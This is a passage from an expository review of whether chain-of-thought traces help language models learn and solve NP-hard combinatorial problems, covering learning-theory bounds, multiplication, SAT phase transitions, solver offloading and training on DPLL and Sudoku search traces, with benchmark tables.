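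Malach allows a different predictor at every step, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps T. A language model uses the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that, in this case, the number of examples needed grows only with log T when training on traces, but can grow in proportion to T when training on answers alone. Both bounds also depend on the VC dimension of the set of possible next-token rules, the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way.

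The difference comes from the number of texts on which a rule's behaviour matters. A set of m T-token traces contains mT known beginnings, each with a known next token. With only the answers, the missing steps could be almost any string, so each input has up to about 2^T possible continuations if tokens are binary. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of these counts, so it scales with log T when traces are available and with T when they are not. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), which builds on this framework, still describes the dependence on length as logarithmic with traces and linear in general without them.

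The gap in computing time is more serious. Joshi and colleagues study a model that repeatedly applies one linear threshold rule to the last d tokens. Given traces, a learner can find a suitable rule in polynomial time by linear programming. Given only answers, about d² examples contain enough information to identify a good rule, whatever the chain's length T, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it if a standard assumption about learning shallow circuits holds. With traces, about d log T examples are enough when that is less than d², but whether learning from answers requires more is an open question.

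Several older assumptions imply the one that Joshi and colleagues use. Two examples are that the RSA encryption function is hard to invert and that no efficient algorithm can prove random satisfiability formulas unsatisfiable. Satisfiability appears here only as a reason why learning from answers is hard. The functions the model learns from traces are all computable in polynomial time.

### Multiplication

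Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, prove that a transformer trained to multiply from factors and products alone needs a number of stochastic gradient steps that is exponential in the number of digits. Multiplication is a single, familiar function, whereas parity with hidden positions is an artificial task, and the proof of its difficulty depends on the number of positions to choose from. The multiplication bound also applies to the stochastic method that practitioners use, unlike the parity bound.

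There is only one multiplication function, so the proof uses a symmetry of transformers to place it in a large family of "multiplication-like" problems. The symmetry is that transformers by themselves treat input positions alike. Members of the family are nearly orthogonal, so a version of the argument about correlations, extended to functions with several output digits, applies to them. The gradient therefore varies very little from one member to another.

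According to He and colleagues, shallow circuits of the kind in TC0 can multiply, so a transformer's limited depth does not rule out multiplication in a single pass. The obstacle in the new theorem is training. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as the numbers get longer, so it does not rule out learning short multiplications from answers.

Long multiplication breaks multiplication into steps that are easy to learn. Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters on written-out multiplications of four-digit numbers. On pairs it had not seen in training, it got 96.9% of the products exactly right, matching a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, the leading general model in 2023, scored 5.3%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the traces, since the models also differed in many other ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite a cleaner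 comparison by Tiedong Liu and Bryan Kian Hsiang Low, in which a transformer failed to learn multi-digit multiplication from answers but succeeded when its training data broke the task into simpler calculations.

### What changes for NP-hard problems

These positive results require the trace to have polynomial length and each step to be easy to learn from the text before it. No known kind of trace meets both conditions on every instance of an NP-hard problem.

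Search traces for satisfiability can meet the second condition. If a backtracking solver follows fixed rules, its next move depends on the formula and the current partial assignment, and a sufficiently detailed trace can divide each move into simple operations. But the trace can become exponentially long, and then the union bound gives no useful guarantee unless the per-step error rate is exponentially small. A solution path meets the first condition because it has at most one assignment per variable, but its steps can be very hard to predict because it leaves out the failed branches that would justify them.

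Joshi and colleagues construct a general class of next-token rules that can imitate any program of length S running for T steps. The number of examples needed depends mainly on S and at most mildly on T, and training with traces takes time polynomial in T. A very short program can solve satisfiability by trying every assignment, so in principle a learner needs only a modest number of traces to learn that program. But for n variables, each full trace has at least 2^n steps in the worst case, so producing and reading even one soon becomes impossible as n grows.

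Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object to the theory on other grounds. The theorems of Malach and of Joshi and colleagues assume that a single rule determines every next token. Traces of an efficient deterministic algorithm meet this assumption, but anyone who can generate them usually has the algorithm already, "so why bother learning it". Human solutions violate it, because people phrase the same step in many ways and often cannot know which of several plausible steps will succeed. The objection matters more for the hope of learning from textbooks than for work that uses an available solver to find out whether a language model can learn its method.

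They also show that one hard step can ruin a trace. The input has 2n bits. The first written step is the parity of n hidden positions, and each later step combines the previous result with one more bit. Under teacher forcing, the model learns the later steps quickly because it always sees a correct first result, but it needs exponentially many updates to learn the first step. When it writes that step itself, it is wrong about half the time, and the error carries through to the answer.

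In this example, the later steps cancel most of the bits in the first one, so the answer is the parity of four input bits. That parity is much easier to learn than the first step. But a model trained on the trace learns the even simpler rule of combining the previous result with one bit, which works only if the previous result is correct. Adding steps can therefore keep a model from learning an easier way to compute the answer.

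### Gains that vary with the task

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of traces on four tasks, using a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch. Every model first had to learn basic facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as their heights or their relations to one another. The training questions that combined several facts involved 90% of the entities, and the test questions involved the other 10%, so a model could not answer the test questions by recalling earlier answers.

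The comparison task is to find the entity with the highest or lowest value, and the sorting task is to put the entities in order. The composition task is to follow a series of relations, for example from a person to an employer and then to the employer's city. The intersection task is to find the one entity that meets several conditions. The table gives accuracy on the held-out entities after 200,000 training steps.

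| Task | Number of items, relations or conditions | Answers only | Traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3 | 91% | 96% |
| Sorting (with partial credit) | 3 | 18% | 92% |
| Sorting (with partial credit) | 4 | 4% | 83% |
| Composition | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection | 2 | 0% | 1% |

All the models, including those trained only on answers, scored 100% on questions about entities that appeared in the combined training questions. Traces determined whether that skill carried over to other entities. They added little for comparison, which the answer-only model had nearly mastered, but were indispensable for composition, where a model cannot look up the second relation until it has the result of the first.

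Larger sorting tasks took longer to learn, even with traces. Pengmei and colleagues fitted curves in which accuracy reaches half its final value after about 55,000 training steps for three entities, 85,000 for four and 118,000 for five. Final accuracy also fell, from 91% for three entities to 80% for five. With more training questions, accuracy rose earlier. Partway through training, the models often gave correct answers after incorrect traces, but this happened less often later.

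Intersecting lists is easy for a computer, so NP-hardness cannot explain the failure. The models usually wrote the right list of candidates for each condition, with 93% accuracy when there were two conditions, but then failed to pick out the entity common to the lists. That last step depends on many earlier tokens at once, and the guarantee of Wies and colleagues requires far more resources in such cases. In theory, a more detailed trace could divide the comparison into small steps. Pengmei and colleagues tried several trace formats without success, but they tested only one model size, so the reason for the failure remains uncertain.

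### Labels in training and steps in use

Models trained on traces also write out steps when they are used, so their success may come from the labels, the extra computation or both. For parity, He and colleagues separated these two effects with a method from Li and colleagues, in which some models predict intermediate results but never get them back as input. They also trained models on answers alone. Their version of parity counts all the bits, so the models don't have to find which positions matter.

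Models that wrote a chain of running parities were always correct on strings of 8 to 256 bits. A second group wrote nothing before the answer but was trained to predict the running parity at every position. These models reached at least 99.7% accuracy in 15 of 18 training runs and stayed at 50% in the other three. A third group, trained only on the final answer, reached 66% on strings of eight bits and 50% on anything longer. The second and third groups both answered without writing any steps, so the difference between them comes from the running-parity labels used in training. For this task, a written chain was unnecessary once training with those labels had succeeded.

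The result was different for the task with 60 possible answers, in which the model combines a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Models trained on answers alone again did no better than chance, but labels at every position helped only up to a length that depended on the number of layers. Accuracy collapsed at 16 rearrangements with two layers and at 64 with four, while models with eight layers still scored 89% at 64. With a chain, four layers were enough at every length tested, because a chain provides extra rounds of computation that labels in training cannot.

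Training on labels does not always find a single-pass solution, even when one exists. He and colleagues included a control task, also with 60 possible answers, that shallow circuits can solve. At a length of 128, models trained on labels without a chain of thought narrowed the answer to four candidates and guessed among them, which gave 25% accuracy.

In the satisfiability experiment by Yang, Srebro and colleagues, answer-only models did little better than guessing even with four variables. A lack of sequential computation probably doesn't explain the failure at that size, because a shallow circuit can test all 16 assignments in parallel. It is more likely that the models had difficulty learning from yes-or-no answers. As formulas grow, there are soon too many assignments to test in parallel, and the model then needs the written steps at inference as well as in training.

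## Does prompting for step-by-step reasoning solve hard combinatorial problems?

Unlike the small transformers in the experiments above, which learned one task from scratch, a general-purpose language model was trained on many kinds of worked solutions, so a user can ask it to reason step by step. On combinatorial problems, which involve choosing among a huge number of arrangements, asking for steps helps much less than the long chains of thought that newer models have learned to write. Those chains also become less reliable as problem instances grow.

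### Easy and hard next steps

Wei and colleagues reported gains from chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics problems. These problems take several steps, but the next one is usually easy to see. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined 50 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of this kind. One simple rule solves 49 of them: find an equation with a single unknown, solve for it, and repeat.

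Kang and colleagues explain why intermediate steps help by imagining that the model fills in a table. If a problem has N quantities with K possible values each, a table of direct answers needs K^N entries, but a table for a step that uses only two quantities needs K². With ten quantities and ten possible values each, the first table has ten billion entries and the second has 100. The table is only an analogy, but it fits their fine-tuning results on GSM8K, where a model learned more from 1,000 worked solutions than from 7,000 bare answers.

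The Game of 24 also has short solutions, but its next step is hard to predict. The player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 4, 6 and 8, one solution is (6 − 4) × (4 + 8), but the player can't tell that 6 − 4 is a good first move until they have found the rest. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompts do badly on this game. Tree of thoughts, in which the model proposes and rates several next steps and a search program follows the most promising ones, does much better. On school mathematics, tree of thoughts helped little, and sampling several chains and taking the most common answer worked better for the same number of tokens. Kang and colleagues attribute this difference to computational hardness, since NP-complete problems probably have no efficient rule for choosing each step.

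Experiments on planning problems also cast doubt on how much models learn from the examples in a prompt. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested models on Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. They found in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) that worked examples helped mainly on problems similar to those examples, even though the examples demonstrated a general procedure.

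Newer models plan far better. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with growing tower heights, widths and numbers of goals. The model's plans were the shortest possible until the product of these three numbers reached about 40,000. Beyond that, it failed often, and its plans were either optimal or completely wrong. LAMA, a conventional planning program, failed at the smallest sizes in the test. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard in general, but these problems may be easier. The experimenters knew the optimal plan length even where LAMA failed, which suggests that the towers had a regular structure that a direct method could exploit.

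### Prompted steps and thinking modes

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask for one. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt, with a chain-of-thought prompt and in thinking mode. The tasks included nurse rostering (assigning nurses to shifts without breaking any staffing rule) and hard logic puzzles like Einstein's puzzle. Each test had 500 instances.

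| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle | Valid nurse rosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 24.4% | 965 | 15.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 35.4% | 2,207 | 51.0% |
| Thinking mode | 73.2% | 3,934 | 86.0% |

The chain-of-thought prompt helped much more with rosters than with puzzles, and thinking mode added a large gain on both. In job-shop scheduling, where the goal is to order tasks on machines so that they all finish as early as possible, GPT-5.4 found an optimal schedule in 11.0% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 77.0% with thinking. A model's training also affects how well it uses a long chain of thought, so length alone does not explain these differences.

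Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, measured how reasoning effort affected performance on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, many of them NP-complete in their general form. The model had to give the whole solution as a list of moves. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of the puzzles with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at the highest setting. Difficulty varied widely by type. Even counting attempts with outside help, the best model on each type solved all 15 puzzles in norinori, a shading puzzle, but five of 15 Sudokus and one of 15 puzzles in each of the three hardest types. The number of moves in a solution predicted a puzzle's difficulty poorly, and how far the solution could be compressed predicted it better.

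The outside help was a program that checked the board after any move and reported which rule the model had broken and where. On the same 84 puzzles, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate at the highest setting from 20.2% to 56.0%. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost no puzzles in a single answer, but it solved 30.0% of a smaller set with the checker. The model still had to do its own searching, but the program kept an accurate record of the board and exposed mistakes before the model built on them.

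The Sudoku scores show a weakness of general-purpose language models, since other neural networks can do much better. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 800,000 parameters on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The network keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, rules some out at every pass, and guesses a digit when it cannot finish by deduction. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles.

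### Showing a search in the prompt

The examples in a prompt can contain any of the records described earlier, from bare answers to search traces. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of example on problems that models had almost never solved. The first gave only answers, the second gave a solution path, and the third, called an algorithm-of-thoughts prompt, demonstrated a backtracking search.

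One task was vertex cover, in which the solver looks for a small set of points that touches every connection in a network. The other was planning a trip through several cities under constraints on dates and flights. Both used the highest of ten difficulty levels, with 100 instances per test.

| Model and task | Thinking mode | Answers only | Solution paths | Search traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, vertex cover | Off | 0% | 1% | 1% |
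| Claude 3.7, vertex cover | On | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7, trip planning | Off | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7, trip planning | On | 4% | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen3, trip planning | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, trip planning | On | 0% | 24% | 30% |

Neither thinking mode nor worked examples achieved much alone, but together they made a large difference. Sampling three answers and keeping the best, or asking the model to revise its answer, never raised success above 9%. Search traces outperformed solution paths in all three cases, but with only 100 instances per test, differences of six or ten percentage points could be due to chance. Qwen3 solved at most 2% of the vertex-cover problems under any condition, so demonstrating a search is not enough if the model cannot carry one out. The models tested date from 2025, and GPT-5.4's results on other problems suggest that newer models can often search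 without a demonstration.

### Valid answers and optimal answers

An answer to an optimisation problem can break a rule, or it can obey every rule without being the best one possible. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, measured these two failures separately. Their benchmark, NLCO, contains 43 problems in routing, packing, scheduling and similar areas, each with 50 instances at three sizes. They took most of the data from standard optimisation libraries, reduced it to a manageable size (for example, 20 locations from a network of 200), and presented it as an everyday situation. The models had to answer without writing code or calling a solver.

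In the table, the first figure is the share of answers that obeyed every rule, and the second is the share that also matched the best solution a conventional solver found.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 98.8% / 91.6% | 97.5% / 76.8% | 95.4% / 60.9% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 98.9% / 90.9% | 98.0% / 72.8% | 95.5% / 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7% / 88.2% | 96.8% / 69.1% | 92.9% / 54.1% |
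| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 93.4% / 72.1% | 86.1% / 47.7% | 78.5% / 31.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 90.7% / 69.9% | 79.1% / 42.4% | 69.4% / 25.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 70.4% / 38.7% | 58.1% / 17.5% | 48.9% / 7.8% |

The models found it much easier to produce a solution that obeyed the rules than an optimal one. The strongest models nearly always gave valid answers, even on large instances, but their share of optimal answers fell by about a third from the small set to the large one. Reasoning mode helped at every size but did not prevent this decline. GPT-5.1 used about 6,600 tokens on a small instance and 16,600 on a large one. With larger token budgets, the share of valid answers rose quickly and levelled off, while the share of optimal answers rose more slowly and levelled off much lower.

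On the large set, Gemini 3 Flash's valid answers were on average about 9% worse than the solver's, and GPT-5.1's were about 19% worse. These percentages are converted from Jiang and colleagues' logarithmic measure, and they do not show whether the models did better than a simple algorithm would.

Success also depended on the structure of the problem. GPT-5.1 found the optimum in 94% of problems about choosing sets, but in only 58% of those about networks, where one choice can affect whether distant parts still fit together. It succeeded in 77% of cases when the goal was to minimise a sum, but in 56% when the goal depended on the single worst item, such as the last job to finish, where one overlooked item can spoil an otherwise good solution. All the models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones probably score higher.

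### Hard instances and large instances

Random 3-SAT shows why instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments. Of the 1,024 assignments for ten variables, on average about 71 satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, and only about three satisfy one with 43.

With few clauses, many assignments satisfy the formula, so a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, and a solver quickly runs into contradictions whatever it guesses. In between, it may have to follow many branches a long way before they fail. For large formulas, the change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable is abrupt, at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) notes that solvers need far more guesses and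 backtracking near this ratio.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used the phase transition to vary difficulty while keeping formulas to ten variables or fewer. In one version of their test, each variable was a dish and each clause was a diner, who was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or declare that none existed. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well with few or many clauses, but fell to about 10% accuracy near the phase transition, where adding worked examples did not help.

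DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, did better on the hard formulas than the other models did on the easy ones. The other models' accuracy on satisfiable formulas rose with the share of assignments that satisfied them, as one would expect if the models were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly changed, and its chains of thought contained guesses, contradictions and backtracking. It still labelled some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Models have since improved. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models began to fail at the third level of a series of increasingly difficult satisfiability problems, but GPT-5 Pro made no mistakes up to the sixth.

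A drop in accuracy near the threshold does not prove that the same formulas are hard for a model and a solver, because the model might be reacting to the number of clauses per variable, which is visible without any search. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) constructed two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same ratio of clauses to variables. One family requires exponentially long resolution proofs, and the other has short ones. At about 60 variables, a standard solver typically ran into 5,550 contradictions on the first family and 117 on the second.

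Problems that were easier for the solver were not consistently easier for the models. Llama 3.3's accuracy was 20 points higher on the family that was easier for the solver, and Mistral Large 3's was 17 points higher, but Llama 4's was 32 points lower. Superficial changes could have a much larger effect. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in formulas based on the pigeonhole principle, without changing their logical content, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%.

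Those verdicts probably involved little search. The models only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and Llama 4 got every random unsatisfiable formula wrong. Verma's harder family is hard for resolution, but its formulas encode parity constraints, so Gaussian elimination refutes them quickly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that find and check assignments in long chains of thought. It does show that a solver's running time is an unreliable measure of how hard an instance is for a language model.

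### Leaving the search to a solver

A model can translate a problem into a formal description and pass it to a conventional solver, instead of searching for a solution in its chain of thought. Wang and Roth compared the two approaches in *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, using GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They tested four NP-hard problems, including the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip that visits every point once, and a travelling salesperson problem with time windows. In one example, the text lists the connections between 30 delivery hubs, mixed with irrelevant details such as how many packages each hub handles.

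In direct reasoning, the model worked out the route itself. In the second method, tree search, it suggested changes to its first answer, and a program tested them and pursued the best. In the third, translation, it only extracted the list of connections, and an ordinary algorithm found the route. Translation gave the best balance of accuracy and tokens. Tree search improved on direct reasoning but used more tokens. The best translation format listed the hubs and their neighbours in the order in which the text mentioned them.

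Jiang and colleagues found a similar advantage on their large instances when models wrote code for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Gemini 3 Flash's share of optimal answers rose from 60.9% to 83.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 53.0% to 80.9% with less than a third as many tokens. o4-mini gained only about three points, so a powerful solver does not help much if the model describes the problem incorrectly.

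Models can also write the search algorithm themselves, but this is harder for NP-complete problems than for similar problems in P. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) paired 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives in P. For example, an efficient algorithm can decide whether two colours are enough to colour a network so that connected points differ, but the same question for three colours is NP-complete. The models wrote Python programs, which had to pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 12 models, passed on 94.4% of the easier problems and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. It always succeeded with two colours and succeeded 52.4% of the time with three.

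Slow search explains little of this gap. Giving the programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so most failures came from wrong or broken programs. The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary wordings, because Sayeedi and colleagues repeatedly rewrote each problem to defeat a panel of other models.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three approaches on 100 problems with 4,577 instances. The model wrote its own search algorithm in Python, described the problem to the OR-Tools solver in Python, or described it to the same solver in MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. The table shows the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds.

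| What the model wrote | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own algorithm in Python | 63.4% | 60.6% | 29.1% |
| A description for OR-Tools in Python | 70.2% | 71.6% | 43.9% |
| A description for OR-Tools in MiniZinc | 52.2% | 54.4% | 30.0% |

The second and third rows use the same solver, so the difference between them is probably due to the models' greater familiarity with Python. But when a MiniZinc description did produce a solution, that solution was the most likely to be correct. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 92.4% of the solutions from MiniZinc were correct, compared with 81.2% of those from its own algorithms.

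Asking the models to make their solvers faster gave median speed-ups of only 3% to 12%. It also cut DeepSeek's accuracy with OR-Tools in Python from 43.9% to 36.5%, although the other two models' overall accuracy with that method hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem the heuristic trap, in which a model may replace a complete search with a quick approximation or add an unchecked limit that excludes the right answer.

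Better testing may avoid this trap. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), LLM agents revised solver descriptions and could check them with a validation program. Claude Fable 5 achieved improvements on 38 of 40 test instances from four optimisation problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 33. These models are newer than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, so their success may come from greater ability as well as from the checks.

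Even with a solver available, reasoning models often try to solve the problem themselves first. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three models to write a program and leave the solving to it, then examined 2,000 of the models' chains of thought. If the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in three chairs, a model that writes down that Ann must sit to the left of Bob is translating the problem, but one that tries Ann in the first chair is already searching for a solution. Such search appeared in 85% of the chains and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

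Working out the answer in the chain of thought was usually redundant, because most of the programs then computed it again. But 9% of the programs that ran reused all or part of the answer from the chain, including any errors. In 19 cases, the program only printed a wrong answer from the chain. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after the chain had reached a wrong answer, 32% found a correct one.

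Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in the problem with placeholders and gave the program the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the search from the chains of thought without reducing accuracy. The models still had to reason about which variables and constraints the program needed, but they did not have to solve the instance to write a correct program.

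## Do models learn to search when they are trained on solver traces?

Prompting can draw only on abilities that a model already has, while training on solver traces is a way to add the ability to search. A conventional program solves many instances and records its guesses, deductions and failures as text, and the model learns to predict that text. Models trained this way often search accurately on instances of the sizes they saw in training. It is hard to tell how much the traces contribute, because few of the experiments include a model trained on answers alone.

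### How DPLL works

The most direct test uses satisfiability and the DPLL procedure, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. A literal is a variable or its negation, so the clause (not x1 or x2) has two literals. Whenever the solver gives a variable a value, it deletes the clauses that are now true and removes the false literals from the others. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

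1. If no clauses are left, the formula is satisfiable.
2. If a clause has lost all its literals, there is a conflict. The solver returns to its most recent guess and tries the opposite value. If it has no guess left to reverse, the formula is unsatisfiable.
3. If a clause has one literal left, that literal must be true. This step is called unit propagation.
4. Otherwise, the solver guesses a value for one of the remaining variables.

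In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer that follows these rules in its chain of thought. It writes down each guess, each forced literal and each return to an earlier guess, then states whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Checking every clause at once

The transformer processes the whole formula each time it generates a token. For p variables, it represents a clause as a list of 2p numbers, one for each literal, with a 1 for every literal in the clause and a 0 for the rest. A second list describes the current assignment, with a 1 for every literal that is not yet false and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results gives the number of literals in the clause that are not yet false.

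The table shows these counts for the four-clause formula from the first section at two points in the failed attempt that starts by setting x1 to true.

| Clause | After guessing x1 true | With x1, x2 and x3 all true |
|---|---|---|
| not x1 or x2 | 1 | 1 |
| not x1 or not x2 or x3 | 2 | 1 |
| not x2 or not x3 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 or x3 | 2 | 2 |

A count of 1 means the remaining literal must be true, so x2 is forced in the first column. A count of 0 is a conflict, so the attempt in the second column fails. A similar calculation, using only the literals that are already true, shows whether the assignment satisfies every clause.

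Attention suits this work because it compares lists of numbers by multiplying and adding them, at all positions in parallel. An attention head can give almost all its weight to the clauses with the lowest count and so detect a conflict or a forced literal in one pass, which means the length of the chain does not depend on the number of clauses. A step-by-step imitation of a Turing machine, like Merrill and Sabharwal's, would have to read the clauses one after another and write a token for every step.

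Pan and colleagues prove that for any p and c, a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer can decide every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses, using at most p·2^(p+1) tokens. The number of weights grows in proportion to p², so their construction uses a larger model for formulas with more variables.

They also built one of these transformers without any training, using a tool that converts a short program into weights. The model could handle up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it gave the right answer on all 102,000 test formulas. Its chains never exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, where p is the number of variables. For 20 variables, that is about 485 tokens, compared with a proven worst-case bound of about 42 million. The chains are shorter because unit propagation fills in forced values, so the solver doesn't have to guess them.

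The observed bound is still exponential. Its exponential part doubles with every 12.5 additional variables, whereas the proven bound doubles with every additional variable. If the observed bound still held at 200 variables, which nobody tested, the chain could reach about 105 million tokens. Conventional solvers handle many formulas with far more than 200 variables.

### Training on DPLL traces

The hand-built model shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training can produce them, Pan and colleagues trained ordinary language models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on traces from a DPLL solver. Each training set contained 500,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

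A model might guess the verdict from superficial features, such as the number of clauses per variable. To prevent this, all the formulas had between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the phase transition. One kind of set also paired each satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one that differed in a single literal. A second kind had random clauses, and a third used some variables and some negations more often than others.

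On new formulas in the same size range, the models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time, even when they were trained on one kind of set and tested on another. Pan and colleagues also checked whether every token in a trace obeyed the rules of DPLL. Between 86% and 99% of the traces passed, depending on the training and test sets. Some correct verdicts therefore followed a trace with at least one illegal step, but most came from a valid search.

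The study doesn't report results for a model trained only on answers. The closest comparison is the experiment by Yang, Srebro and colleagues described earlier, where models trained that way did little better than guessing on small random formulas. Those models and their training sets differed from the study's, but the gap in performance is so large that the traces probably account for most of it.

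### Sudoku by trial and error

Solving Sudoku can similarly be divided into deduction and guessing. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a 42-million-parameter version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 on traces of a depth-first search. This search follows one guess as far as it can before trying another.

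Each token in a trace stands for a whole move, such as 357 for placing a 7 in row 3, column 5. The solver first fills in every cell that the basic rules determine, such as a cell with only one possible digit or the only cell in a row that can hold a 4. When the rules determine no more cells, the solver writes a marker, guesses a digit and applies the rules again. If a cell has no possible digit left, the solver writes a dead-end marker and tries another digit in the cell where it last guessed.

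Several moves are often equally valid at the same point, so Giannoulis and colleagues changed the training objective to accept all of them. For a set S of valid next moves, training minimises

−Σ log p(i), summed over every move i in S,

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to move i. Ordinary training would treat the one move that happened to be in the record as correct and the others as mistakes. The new objective made the model learn the rules faster.

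The model solved 98.9% of 100,000 new random puzzles. Giannoulis and colleagues did not train the same GPT-2 model on puzzles and finished grids alone, but they compared it with several other networks:

| Model | What it learned from | Random puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 version | Rules, guesses and dead ends | 98.9% |
| Recurrent Transformer | Finished grids | 92.6% |
| Recurrent Relational Network | Finished grids | 92.4% |
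| Earlier model with the same architecture as the GPT-2 version | Logical deductions without guesses | About 67% |

The second and third networks are specialised for this kind of problem and predict the whole grid directly. They trained on puzzles from the same generator as the GPT-2 version, so their scores are the closest thing to an answer-only baseline. By that measure, search traces let a general-purpose design outscore specialised ones by about six percentage points. The last row only partly isolates the effect of guessing, because the earlier model trained only on puzzles that seven standard strategies can solve. Even on puzzles of that type, the earlier model solved 87% and the search-trained model solved 99.5%.

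Giannoulis and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of guesses. They found that 99.8% of random Sudokus need at most one well-chosen guess. They call such a guess a backdoor, because the basic rules can then finish the puzzle. A correct digit is not always a backdoor, since the rules may get stuck again after it is placed.

In the new version, the model makes one guess, applies the rules and starts again from the beginning if they do not finish the grid. If the backdoors together have probability q, the model needs 1/q guesses on average, or 2.5 when q = 0.4. Training minimised this expected number directly. The earlier objective is less suitable here because it penalises a model for giving any valid guess a low probability, even when the model is almost certain to pick one that works.

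The median puzzle took 1.5 guesses with the new objective and 2.2 with the old one. Someone who knew the solution but not which cells were backdoors would need 2.3 guesses if they filled in cells at random. Accuracy also rose to 99.8%, although the training traces no longer contained any failed guesses. The model still searched, since it could now restart as often as necessary, but its individual traces were solution paths.

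The result also shows that these puzzles require little search, since a model that applies the basic rules reliably and can test one guess at a time will solve nearly all of them. Giannoulis and colleagues acknowledge that depth-first search soon becomes impractical as problems grow. They also report 99% accuracy on an NP-complete version of satisfiability in which exactly one literal in each clause must be true.

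### Experiments with an answer-only control

In *GraphThought*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model, Llama 3 8B, either on direct answers or on answers with written steps, a comparison that the previous two studies lack. All ten tasks were graph problems, of which four have polynomial-time algorithms and six are NP-hard.

For the easier tasks, a program wrote down the steps of a known algorithm. For harder ones, such as finding the largest set of points with no two connected, a solver found a good solution. A program then added its points one at a time and described the state of the problem after each addition. These traces show the path to a solution, including which point comes next and which points it rules out, but not how the solver chose the points.

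The table gives the share of answers on the NP-hard tasks that were optimal, with 500 instances for each size. Large graphs had 15 to 30 nodes in the first three tasks and 10 to 20 in the others.

| Task | Small, answers only | Small, with steps | Large, answers only | Large, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unconnected set | 97.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| Smallest vertex cover | 93.0% | 97.2% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
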